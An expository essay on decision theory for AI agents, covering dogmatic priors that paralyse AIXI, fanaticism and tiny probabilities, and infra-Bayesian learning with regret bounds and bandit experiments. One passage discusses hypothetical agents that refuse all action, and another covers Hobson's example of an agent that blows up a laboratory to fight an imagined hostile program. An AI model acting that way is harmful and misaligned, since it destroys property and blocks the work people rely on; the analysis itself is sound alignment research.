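The proof adds an environment ν, which behaves just like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, it gets zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. The new mixture is

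ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

These weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their ratio matters. The agent gives ν a share 1/(1 + ε) of its total belief and ξ a share ε/(1 + ε).

Both environments treat π in the same way, so following π is worth as much under ξ′ as under ξ, which is more than ε. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Departing is therefore worth at most

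ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

Let π be the policy of doing nothing, let ε be 0.01, and suppose that doing nothing is worth 0.02 under ξ. The agent is then about 99% sure that any action leads to hell, so acting is worth at most 0.0099. It therefore does nothing, even if acting would in fact earn the maximum reward at every step.

ε sets both how badly π can do before the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent follows it and how much weight the original mixture keeps. A smaller ε extends the guarantee to worse policies but requires a more lopsided prior.

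More experience doesn't help, because ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. Their predictions differ only about what happens after a departure from π, and the agent could find that out only by departing. It has already taken the value of finding out into account. If there were no hell, the gain would be at most 1, and the agent gives this possibility a weight of less than ε.

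AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows. An agent that does nothing can therefore learn precisely how little reward this earns, without learning anything about the alternatives. Similarly, if π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, the agent will keep following π and earn a third of the available reward, although guessing at random would earn half.

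The problem arises only if the agent takes permanent losses into account. An agent that cares only about its next reward isn't deterred by the prospect of zero reward forever, so it learns to predict sequences well. Leike and Hutter also mention a class of environments in which no mistake is permanent. In these environments, a sufficiently patient Bayesian agent eventually does as well as possible.

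### Whether a better choice of machine would help

Nobody has to use such a contrived prior, but expected utility theory doesn't explain what is wrong with it. One proposal is to require that the machine and some ordinary reference machine can each simulate the other using a short translation program. At ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one. The number of extra bits the ordinary machine needs to run programs written for the dogmatic one depends mainly on how hard π is to describe, and "do nothing" is very easy to describe. The proposal may therefore exclude complicated dogmas but allow the one that leads to paralysis. It also leaves open how to choose the reference machine.

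Another solution is to make the agent explore even when exploring looks bad under its prior. The computer scientist Tor Lattimore designed such an agent, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take exploratory actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can even meet the standard by falling into an inescapable trap, since its poor performance is then the best still possible. Forced exploration therefore helps an agent that wrongly believes exploring leads to hell, but it is a terrible policy if that belief is correct.

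Defenders of Solomonoff's prior also argue that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Each Solomonoff prior gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other Solomonoff prior gives it, so any two of them almost certainly come to agree about what the agent will observe next. This result covers only what the agent observes, so it doesn't help an agent with a dogmatic prior learn about actions it never takes.

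The argument also has a problem even for prediction. No algorithm can calculate a Solomonoff prior, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every sequence. The usual response is to use a computable approximation, but different approximations can disagree however much evidence they have in common.

The reason comes from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable prior, we can build a sequence by calculating at each step which bit the prior assigns the lower probability, and writing that bit. Each bit has a probability of at most ½ given the earlier ones, so the prior gives the first twenty bits a probability of less than one in a million, and this falls towards zero as the sequence continues. Yet a short program can produce the sequence, since it only has to run the prior and write the less probable bit each time. Every computable prior therefore rules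 out some pattern that a computer could produce.

Two approximations may rule out different patterns. When that happens, the philosophers Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showed, at least one of them gives some probability to a future in which the same evidence pushes the two towards complete disagreement. So the defender faces a dilemma:

- If the agent uses the ideal prior, the effects of choosing a machine fade, but the agent can't calculate its own probabilities.
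- If the agent uses an approximation, it can calculate them, but the effects of its initial choice may never fade.

Requiring every approximation to rule out the same patterns would restore the agreement, but only by assuming in advance that those patterns don't occur, and the prior was supposed to make no such assumptions. A defender might instead say that the ideal prior contains the agent's real beliefs and the approximation only reports them. But it isn't clear what would make an uncomputable prior the real belief of an agent whose brain or program can only compute.

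### Tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs

An ordinary prior can also cause trouble if utilities have no upper limit. Suppose two actions might each bring a payoff of 10¹⁵, with probabilities of 1.0 × 10⁻¹² and 1.1 × 10⁻¹². These chances contribute 1,000 and 1,100 to the actions' expected values. If the actions' other consequences differ by less than 100 in expected value, the difference of 10⁻¹³ between the probabilities determines the choice.

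A difference of 100 is much smaller than the agent's likely error. If the agent's estimate of either probability could be wrong by 10⁻¹², its estimate of the action's value could be wrong by 1,000. The choice is therefore an epsilon-comparison, even though the agent uses neither maximin nor a credal set. A prior over programs doesn't prevent such comparisons, because a program that is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight but may describe a payoff a million times as large.

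*Pascal's mugging* is the standard example. In Rethink Priorities' essay *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, a stranger asks for your wallet, which contains $1, and promises to give you $1 billion tomorrow. If your utility is measured in money and you think the probability that he will pay is two in a billion, you gain $1 on average by handing over the wallet.

But the philosopher Bradley Monton points out that you should also consider a second mugger, who might offer $2 billion to someone who still has a wallet. If the probability that he appears and pays is above one in two billion, you should keep your wallet for him. Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to know whether it is above that threshold.

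Possible disasters can lead to inaction in the same way. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines *fanaticism* as the view that any good outcome is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough good, and any bad outcome is better than a tiny chance of an extreme enough disaster. In the protected case of the running example, suppose the project's failure were worth −10¹⁵. The threshold for staying at home then falls from 0.375 to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ for both an expected utility maximiser and a maximin agent, so almost any doubt about the model keeps them at home.

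### The case for accepting fanatical verdicts

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why these verdicts are hard to reject. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then that one for a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worth making, because it multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works with a probability of less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

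If each exchange is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. A theory that implies this is *reckless*. A theory that isn't reckless must either violate transitivity or be *timid*, which means that at some point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a slight drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity implausible, and they aren't inclined to give up transitivity.

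Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless option. He compares a donation that is certain to save one person from malaria with a donation to research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He shares the intuition that saving the one person is better, but doubts we should trust it, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false positive rate of one in a hundred as when the rate was one in a million.

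Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism doesn't make an agent less sensitive to tiny differences. He says that if the agent accepts that multiplying every payoff in two gambles by the same positive number never changes which is better, their comparisons must depend on tiny changes even more than a fanatic's do. A timid theory has a similar difficulty, since it gives enormous importance to a slight drop in probability somewhere along the devil's series.

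That is a strong reply to someone who rejects fanaticism because it depends on tiny differences, but it doesn't help an agent that accepts fanaticism and still can't tell 1.0 × 10⁻¹² from 1.1 × 10⁻¹². Wilkinson defends a ranking of gambles whose probabilities are given, and this agent doesn't know which gamble it faces.

*Against Anti-Fanaticism* argues that a general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: preferences shouldn't run in a circle, they should respect a minimal form of dominance, and any outcome could be better or worse than it is. It concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should have incomplete preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. But an agent with such preferences has no ranking of some gambles, just as under maximality.

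### Putting a limit on utility

An agent can avoid fanaticism by having a bounded utility function. If no outcome can have a utility above 1,000, an outcome with probability 10⁻¹² can add at most a billionth to an action's expected utility, however many lives or years are at stake. The agent can therefore turn down the muggers and the devil's later offers.

How high the bound is matters, though. The two probabilities in the example differ by 10⁻¹³, so with a bound of 10¹³ the difference can still shift expected utility by 1. An agent that lowers the bound until such small differences in probability stop mattering must be nearly indifferent between a large benefit and a vastly larger one.

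Beckstead and Thomas illustrate timidity with a machine that has a 0.1 probability of saving 1,000 lives. You can modify it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This seems an obvious improvement. Each further modification multiplies the larger payoff by ten and reduces the smaller one by one life. After a thousand modifications in total, the machine has a 0.099 probability of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves none. A timid theory can imply that this final machine is no better than the original.

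They also object that a bound makes the value of what we do here depend on what happens far away. If a great many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago, the world may already be close to the upper limit of value. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then add almost nothing. Applying the bound to the difference an agent makes, rather than to the world as a whole, avoids this, but two agents who together save a vast number of lives would then value their joint achievement less than the sum of their separate contributions.

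Finally, bounding utility does not fix a dogmatic prior. AIXI's rewards already lie between 0 and 1, so hell is only a reward of zero, but it still deters the agent because the prior makes it so probable.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another response is to round very small probabilities down to zero. Monton defends this partly on the grounds that you only live once. Suppose one option gives you a 0.1% chance of winning 1,000,000 and otherwise costs you 10, while another gives you 990 for certain. The gamble has a higher expected value, 990.01, but will almost certainly leave you worse off. If you could repeat it millions of times, the rare wins would make up for the losses, but you can't. Wilkinson replies that this argument is less convincing for moral decisions, because so many people make them that even very unlikely outcomes will sometimes occur.

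Rounding down requires a threshold, and any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Monton infers his own from the St Petersburg game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads and win $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected value, so the total is infinite. Monton would pay $50 to play, so he ignores games longer than fifty tosses and puts his threshold at about one in two quadrillion. But this doesn't explain why $50 is the right amount to pay.

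The philosopher Nicholas Smith offers a more principled argument. He says that decision-making is a practical activity and that every practical standard has to tolerate small errors, so an agent may treat a sufficiently small probability as zero. Wilkinson objects that this new standard would also have to tolerate small errors. If an agent may ignore probabilities below some level, tolerance should let the agent ignore those below twice that level, then three times, until the agent may ignore all probabilities.

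Whether a probability is small enough to round down also depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. The probability of a car accident on the way to the shop might be 1 in 100,000, but the probability of one in any particular inch of the journey is far smaller. If you round down the probability for each inch separately, you have no reason to wear a seatbelt. Some versions of the rule avoid this by ignoring only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, up to a fixed total probability.

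Even with a single prior, rules that ignore small probabilities have a problem when many people face the same choice. For example, imagine that an asteroid will destroy all life on Earth unless a missile hits it, and a billion people can each fire one missile with a one in a billion chance of hitting. If everyone fires and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one hit is about 63%. But if everyone rounds one in a billion down to zero, nobody fires. A defender can say that people should consider the group's probability of success. That solves this example, but it gives up the idea that each agent can ignore a chance because it is small.

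### The limited resolution of evidence

Rethink Priorities thinks these objections apply mainly to rounding down known chances, such as those of a fair coin. The essay's alternative argument is based on how finely evidence can distinguish between probabilities. A weather forecaster may be able to distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%. Evidence about very improbable events is usually worse, and you aren't required to base decisions on distinctions it doesn't support.

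This gives a less arbitrary threshold, since it depends on the quality of the evidence. It also suits the example of 1.0 × 10⁻¹² and 1.1 × 10⁻¹², which the agent could treat as equal. But treating them as equal is different from treating both as zero. If the agent's error is 10⁻¹³, it can't rank the two probabilities, but it knows that both are well above zero and that either action is worth roughly 1,000. Rounding them to zero is reasonable only if the evidence is consistent with a probability of zero. In that case, the evidence is also consistent with probabilities higher than the agent's estimate, which would make the actions worth more.

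Rethink Priorities recognises this difficulty in a harder version of the missile case. You know only that the probability of hitting the asteroid is between zero and 1 in 900 million. If a missile costs c and stopping the asteroid is worth b, you should fire when the probability is above c/b, but c/b may lie inside that range. Rounding the probability down to zero ignores what may be a real chance to save the world.

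The essay's best answer is that you may act on any probability in the range, and that the stakes should influence your choice. Failing to fire a missile that would have worked is much worse than wasting one, so you should act on a high probability. The answer is less clear if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to push the asteroid towards Earth. If there are many such possibilities on both sides, you have to balance tiny probabilities you can't estimate, and rounding them all down seems more reasonable.

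A commenter objected that choosing a probability because of its consequences looks like motivated reasoning, since an outcome doesn't become more probable by being worse. The commenter thought such a choice belongs in a decision rule, not in an account of what to believe. That seems right, and it means the agent no longer has a single prior. Its evidence gives it a credal set, and it needs a rule for acting on that set. The agent fires the missile if the rule is to use whichever probability makes inaction look worst, and stays at home if the rule is to use zero.

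*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, recommends setting formal decision theory aside when values become huge, on the grounds that it breaks under such conditions and that people managed without it for most of history. This is sensible advice for someone who meets Pascal's mugger. It is less useful for choosing between two long shots whose probabilities the agent can't tell apart, because the agent still has to choose one, and setting the theory aside doesn't improve the agent's estimate of the odds.

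## Infra-Bayesianism's prior over partly specified models

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism combines an ordinary prior with maximin over credal sets. The agent has a prior over hypotheses, each of which is a credal set that describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. It applies maximin only within each hypothesis. An agent with just a single prior has to assign a probability to everything, and maximin over one very wide credal set may recommend only the null action.

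This is a reply to premise 2 of the dilemma. A hypothesis on which an action goes badly still lowers that action's score, but only in proportion to the hypothesis's weight.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the world exactly. This is unlikely, because the world contains the agent and often other agents just as complex. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, says the most realistic case is the one where no hypothesis is exactly right. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents dogmatically believe that the world is computationally simple, because all their hypotheses are. A hypothesis that describes only part of the world can be simple and true even if the world as a whole is not simple.

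If the hypotheses are the sets C₁, C₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, a policy π gets the score

score(π) = Σ wᵢ × (lowest expected utility of π over Cᵢ).

The meteor example showed that giving a small weight to a hypothesis that rules nothing out amounts to choosing a small ε. For a single choice, the theory therefore gives the same answer as a credal set of limited width, and Kosoy notes that you can treat the whole prior as one large hypothesis. The two approaches differ more when the agent can learn.

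### A bet on every second bit

Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits. One hypothesis, which we can call Pattern, is that every even-numbered bit is 0. It contains every distribution under which those bits are certain to be 0, whatever the distribution implies about the odd-numbered bits. A second hypothesis, Open, contains every distribution over sequences.

Suppose the agent can bet on the next bit or pass. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1. Pattern has weight 0.7 and Open has weight 0.3.

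| Choice | Worst case under Pattern | Worst case under Open | Score | Maximin over one pooled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 0 at an even position | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Bet on 0 at an odd position | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The infra-Bayesian agent bets at even positions and passes at odd ones. If it pooled the two sets, it would never bet, because Open contains every distribution in Pattern. Critics describe this paralysis, and here the prior prevents it.

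If the agent could bet only once, it would bet only if Pattern had a weight above one half. In a long sequence, a much smaller weight is enough. Suppose the agent plans to bet on 0 at each even position until it loses. Under Pattern it wins all n bets, and under Open at worst it loses the first bet and stops. If Pattern has a weight of only 0.01, the plan scores 0.01n − 0.99, which is positive once n reaches 100.

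A single prior can sometimes learn such a pattern too. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which implies that a Solomonoff prior learns that the even bits are 0 even if no computer could produce the odd ones. But no algorithm can compute that prior. It was also an open question whether the prior would still learn the pattern if the even bits were only usually 0.

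### Updating without abandoning the plan

Suppose there are 100 even positions, Pattern has a weight of 0.01, and the agent has won its first two bets. If it now conditions every distribution on what it has seen, Open again contains every possible continuation, including ones where the next bet loses. Open also contains a distribution that predicted every bit so far, so it isn't clear why Open's weight should fall. If the weights stay the same, continuing for the remaining 98 even positions scores 0.01 × 98 − 0.99 = −0.01, so the agent stops even though it won both bets.

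A rule is *dynamically consistent* if the agent never regrets its plan in this way merely because it has made an observation it had planned for. Kosoy and Appel achieve this by keeping track of value in the branches that didn't happen. For each distribution in a hypothesis, the agent stores two things:

- the part of the distribution that covers histories still possible, which it doesn't scale back up to a total of 1;
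- a number b, the expected utility that the distribution assigned to histories the agent has now ruled out.

Leaving the first part unscaled would make things worse without b. If a distribution gave an observation a probability of 1%, its remaining weights would add up to 0.01, and every action would look nearly worthless under it. When utilities are positive, the distribution that predicted the observation worst would tend to determine the minimum. Adding b corrects this by including the value from the other branches, which is most of such a distribution's value.

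In the betting example, Open contains a distribution under which the agent loses its first bet. The agent has ruled out that history, but b still includes the loss of 1. Under any distribution where the agent wins its first two bets, its total is at least 1, even if it loses the third. The minimum under Open therefore stays at −1 whatever the agent does next, so Open no longer affects its choice. The agent keeps betting because of Pattern.

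This also helps with the earlier example in which a favourable test made a maximin agent more worried about its model. With a protected null action and ε = 0.36, the project is worth 0.512 before the test. If the model's failure could produce either test result, conditioning each distribution lowers the project's value below 0.5 after either result. An agent that updates this way stays at home whatever the test shows, although it would have gone ahead without the test. The infra-Bayesian agent sticks to its original plan and goes ahead.

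The agent can't calculate b without a utility function, so its updated beliefs depend partly on what it values. Someone who wants credal sets to represent only the evidence might object, even if the resulting plan is sensible.

### What the agent is guaranteed

The main result concerns agents that care about the distant future. Let γ be the *discount factor*, the number just below 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. Let U(π, e) be the discounted average utility of policy π in environment e, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A hypothesis H guarantees the value

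V(H) = max over π of (min over e in H of U(π, e)).

The policy's regret on H is V(H) minus the lowest value the policy gets in any environment that H allows. A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret on every hypothesis in the class tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

The guarantee is that if the class is learnable and the true environment e satisfies a hypothesis H in it, then

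U(π, e) ≥ V(H) − r, where r tends to 0 as γ tends to 1.

For a finite or infinite list of hypotheses, an agent that maximises its score gets this guarantee under any prior that gives every hypothesis positive weight. The exact weights don't matter in the limit. This partly answers premise 1, since a patient agent needs a prior but doesn't have to justify every number in it.

If the environment satisfies several hypotheses, all their guarantees hold, so the agent gets at least the highest one. Open is true of every sequence and guarantees only what the agent would get by passing. If Pattern is also true, the agent still gets at least what Pattern guarantees. Adding Open to the list of hypotheses therefore only delays an infra-Bayesian agent, whereas a maximin agent stops betting when Open is added to its pooled set.

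In a bandit problem, each hypothesis assigns every lever a credal set of payoffs. The agent can learn by pulling the lever with the best average so far and trying the others less and less often. If the true hypothesis guarantees an average of 0.6 from some lever, the agent stays with a different lever only while that one averages about 0.6 or more. Murphy, who picks the worst case, can mislead the agent by giving a bad lever high payoffs for a while, but the agent switches soon after they drop. Every class of such bandits is learnable. So are some classes in which the agent's actions change its situation but it can always return to where it was.

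Irreversible mistakes can make a class of hypotheses unlearnable. Suppose the first action leads to heaven and the second to hell under one hypothesis, and the outcomes are swapped under another. If the agent chooses the first action with probability p, its regret is 1 − p under the first hypothesis and p under the second. At least one of these is one half or more, however patient the agent is.

The bit sequence can include a trap. Suppose Open also allows a lost bet to make the agent lose 1 at every later even position, while passing remains safe. With a weight of 0.01 on Pattern, betting scores 0.01n − 0.99n, which is negative for every n, so the agent never bets. If the same losses could follow whether the agent bet or passed, they would cancel out of the comparison. The guarantee therefore does not prevent paralysis in the protected case, where the null action is safe and mistakes are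 permanent. The hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior has the same structure. Kosoy regards traps as largely separate from the problem her theory addresses.

### How fast an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study how much reward an agent loses while it learns. The agent makes T choices, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Its regret is T times the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees per choice, minus the total reward it receives. They call a class of hypotheses learnable if the regret grows no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1, which means the regret per choice shrinks to zero as T grows.

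Their main tool is the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for precise models. At each step, the agent has an estimate of what each action would lead to. A good choice either earns nearly as much as the hypotheses guarantee or produces evidence that helps the agent tell them apart. Roughly, the coefficient measures the regret the agent can't avoid on hypotheses that are within a distance ε of its estimate. (This ε is a measure of error, not the ceiling in the running example.)

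With credal sets, a hypothesis is close to the estimate if the estimate lies in its set or near it. A broad hypothesis is therefore close to almost any estimate. Appel and Kosoy prove the bound

regret ≤ 2T × coefficient(ε) + α + 2Tδ,

where α limits how much the estimates exaggerate the rewards, δ is the probability that the limits on the agent's errors fail, and ε shrinks as the estimates improve. If the coefficient falls at least as fast as some power of ε, and the total estimation errors grow more slowly than T, the class is learnable. If the coefficient falls more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class.

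The term α is necessary because an estimate can satisfy a true hypothesis and still be wrong. Suppose the hypothesis is that a lever's average reward is at least 0.7. If the true average is 0.8 and the agent keeps predicting 0.9, the hypothesis gives it no reason to change its prediction. Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the market's predictions fall outside the set that hypothesis allows. An extra, pessimistic bettor profits if the predictions are too optimistic. The market sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant, so none of them can keep winning forever.

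For tasks that consist of repeated episodes, the new algorithms reduce the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to T^(1/2), ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of episodes. Over a million episodes, these terms are 10,000 and 1,000. For a class of bandits whose hypotheses form a space of dimension Z, Kosoy's regret bound in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) grew with Z², and the new bound grows with Z. The paper doesn't address computational efficiency, so the algorithms may take too long to run. The setting also excludes permanent traps, because each choice or episode starts afresh.

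### Fighting imaginary adversaries

Donald Hobson, commenting on the 2020 introduction to infra-Bayesianism, argued that a sufficiently broad set of hypotheses doesn't affect the agent's actions, because anything could happen whatever it does. A narrower set may be worse, because the agent then has a chance of beating an imaginary adversary and uses resources to fight it. In his example, the agent understands most of physics but not how one particle behaves, and someone processes data about that particle on an insecure computer. The agent assumes the data contain a hostile program that has taken over the computer, and blows up the laboratory.

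Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesian agents start with a prior over hypotheses, not complete Knightian uncertainty about everything. An answer to another reader, who worried that the agent would burn all available energy to keep an adversary from using it, shows how this helps. Suppose one hypothesis is that the world is normal, and another is that Murphy can do more damage when there is more energy. As with the meteor, the weights limit the precautions. If the second hypothesis has a weight of 0.001, burning the energy would have to save about a thousand times as much under that hypothesis as it loses under the normal one.

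This answers Hobson only if some hypotheses with enough weight exclude the hostile data. Such a hypothesis has to limit what the particle can do, but it doesn't have to predict the particle's behaviour exactly. If a hypothesis doesn't constrain the particle at all, it allows the data to form a hostile program, and maximin within that hypothesis has to account for this possibility. If every hypothesis allows it, changing their weights doesn't help. The agent may also be unable to learn by experiment that the data are harmless, because a hostile takeover could be a trap, meaning a state it can't recover from.

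Hobson also claimed that the agent would treat the output of a pseudorandom number generator as a hostile superintelligence until proved otherwise. Kosoy answered that no efficient algorithm can distinguish good pseudorandom numbers from random ones, so a computationally limited infra-Bayesian agent cannot either. The hypothesis that the numbers are random therefore works as well for that agent as one that describes the generator.

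### A stroke and a hot stove

Another commenter pointed out that, in the worst case, he might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but that he doesn't choose policies by how well they do in that case. Kosoy replied that the agent can have a hypothesis that limits the probability of a stroke, and that it would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly. She said the theory assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

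The update rule lets the agent learn that a stroke is unlikely, even though surviving today doesn't rule out a stroke tomorrow. Suppose one hypothesis limits the daily probability of a stroke to one in 100,000, and another, with a weight of 0.1, leaves the probability open. If every day of life is worth having, the worst case under the open hypothesis is a stroke on the first day. After the agent survives that day, the update rule still counts a first-day stroke as the worst case, whatever the agent does next, so the open hypothesis stops affecting its choices. On the first day, however, the agent prepares as if the probability of a stroke were about 10%.

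The same way of updating can make an agent careless. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, but can't explain why so many other things are going well, since a malevolent Murphy wouldn't allow that. The agent therefore has no hypothesis under which it needs a good plan for this situation, and so no reason to avoid touching the stove.

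A numerical example shows why the guarantee allows this. Suppose the agent loses 2 points for every bit that is 1 and 1 point every time it touches the stove, and it can't influence the bits. If its only hypothesis leaves the bits unspecified, the hypothesis guarantees only that the agent can keep its loss to 2 points per turn, the amount it would lose if every bit were 1 and it never touched the stove. If the bits actually alternate between 0 and 1, the agent can touch the stove every turn and still lose an average of 2 points per turn, which is no worse than the guarantee.

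A hypothesis that every second bit is 0 would prevent this, because it guarantees a loss of no more than 1 per turn. A hypothesis can help even if it describes the sequence only partly. Suppose a bit is 0 when its position is divisible by a perfect square greater than 1, such as 4 or 9, and is 1 otherwise. About 61% of the bits are then 1s, so an agent that always touches the stove loses about 2.2 per turn. The simpler hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 guarantees a loss of at most about 1.33 per turn, so an agent that learns this hypothesis can't keep touching the stove. Nobody knows how many such hypotheses an agent would need in the real world, and the post concludes that the general guarantees are still pretty weak.

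### Why assume the worst at all

Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory for the Alignment Newsletter, found its use of the worst case odd. He thought the best case might give the same results if the rest of the theory changed to match, and that risk aversion wasn't enough to justify the worst case. Kosoy replied that the theory uses the worst case to get guarantees. If the true environment satisfies a hypothesis, the agent will do at least as well as the worst case under that hypothesis, whereas the best case provides no such guarantee. Shah accepted this part of the answer.

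He remained unsure what determines which distributions belong in a set. Suppose the odd bits come from another agent that seems slightly more likely to choose 1 than 0. A risk-averse agent might make a small bet on 1, but an agent that leaves the odd bits completely open would never bet on them. Someone in the thread suggested adding a second hypothesis, that some odd bits are predictable. The agent could then bet occasionally and stop if it kept losing. It would do well if the second hypothesis were true and lose little otherwise, as in the example with Pattern and Open.

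Kosoy later looked for rules other than maximin under which an agent can learn. One family takes a weighted average of an action's best and worst expected utility under a hypothesis, and she reports that every rule in this family makes some natural classes learnable. A rule that adds the worst cases for two different reward functions generally doesn't make such classes learnable. She left open whether any other interesting rules allow learning. If none do, learnability would be a new argument for maximin, though it wouldn't favour maximin over the weighted averages.

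### Dividing uncertainty between the sets and the prior

Kaarel, who criticised maximality in the 2024 discussion, also objected that the results depend on how an agent divides its uncertainty between the sets and the prior. To see how serious this can be, suppose the agent in the running example has three models and gives each a weight of one third. The project succeeds under the first two and fails under the third, and the protected null action is worth 0.5.

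| How the agent groups the models | Score of the project | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate hypotheses | 0.533 | Project |
| First and second together, third separate | 0.533 | Project |
| First separate, second and third together | 0.267 | Nothing |
| All three together | 0 | Nothing |

Each group's weight is the sum of the weights of its models, so only the grouping has changed. Putting the second model with the third lets Murphy always choose the third.

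Kosoy and Appel don't seem to have answered this objection directly. Kosoy's remark about assuming the worst only about the unknowable suggests one answer, which is to leave something open only if the agent could never learn it. That would favor separating the second and third models if evidence could distinguish them. But an agent often can't tell in advance what it will be able to learn. Under the guarantee, the weights stop mattering for a patient agent with a learnable class, but how the models are grouped into hypotheses still matters. If the second model is true, a hypothesis containing only that model guarantees 0.8, while one that also contains the third guarantees only the 0.5 from doing nothing.

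### Two experiments with slot machines

The grouping also determines the results of the first experiments with an infra-Bayesian agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) checks that its agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when each hypothesis is a single distribution, then tests it on two bandits.

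The first has two levers. Lever 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism chooses the probabilities again before every pull, so past payoffs don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls lever 2, which pays at least 0.4 on average. Its largest possible regret is 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls lever 1.

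The Bayesian agents in this test each had a prior concentrated on one corner of the possible range, and some of these priors favour lever 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have picked lever 2. The test therefore shows that a Bayesian agent with a badly chosen prior can do worse than maximin, but not that every Bayesian agent will.

The second bandit is a harder test. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the agent has to learn which is which. A safe world has no other payoffs, but in a risky world the better-paying lever also has a small chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts an ordinary prior on which lever pays better, but has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents give risky worlds a fixed prior probability. Some choose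 greedily, while others use *Thompson sampling*, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as if it were true.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
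| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, and far better than one with a very inaccurate prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues attribute this to the infra-Bayesian agent's continuing Knightian uncertainty about the risky worlds. The results table has no row for a Bayesian agent that wrongly expects danger in a mostly safe world, which would have been the natural comparison.

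The figures fit runs of 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped lever. In a safe world, each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to the agent's regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the agent pulled it 99 times out of 100. The agent had learned which lever gave the higher reward and then avoided it, because that lever would be the trapped one in a risky world.

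This is the protected case again. The worse lever is worth 0.3 in either kind of world, while the better one is worth 0.7 in a safe world and 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 in a risky one. The earlier formula for the threshold gives

(0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 + 9.3) = 0.04.

Once the agent knows which lever gives more reward, it should avoid that lever if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids it at any probability, because the experimenters put the difference between safe and risky worlds inside the set rather than the prior. If they had given the risky worlds a prior weight of 2%, the agent would have pulled the higher-reward lever.

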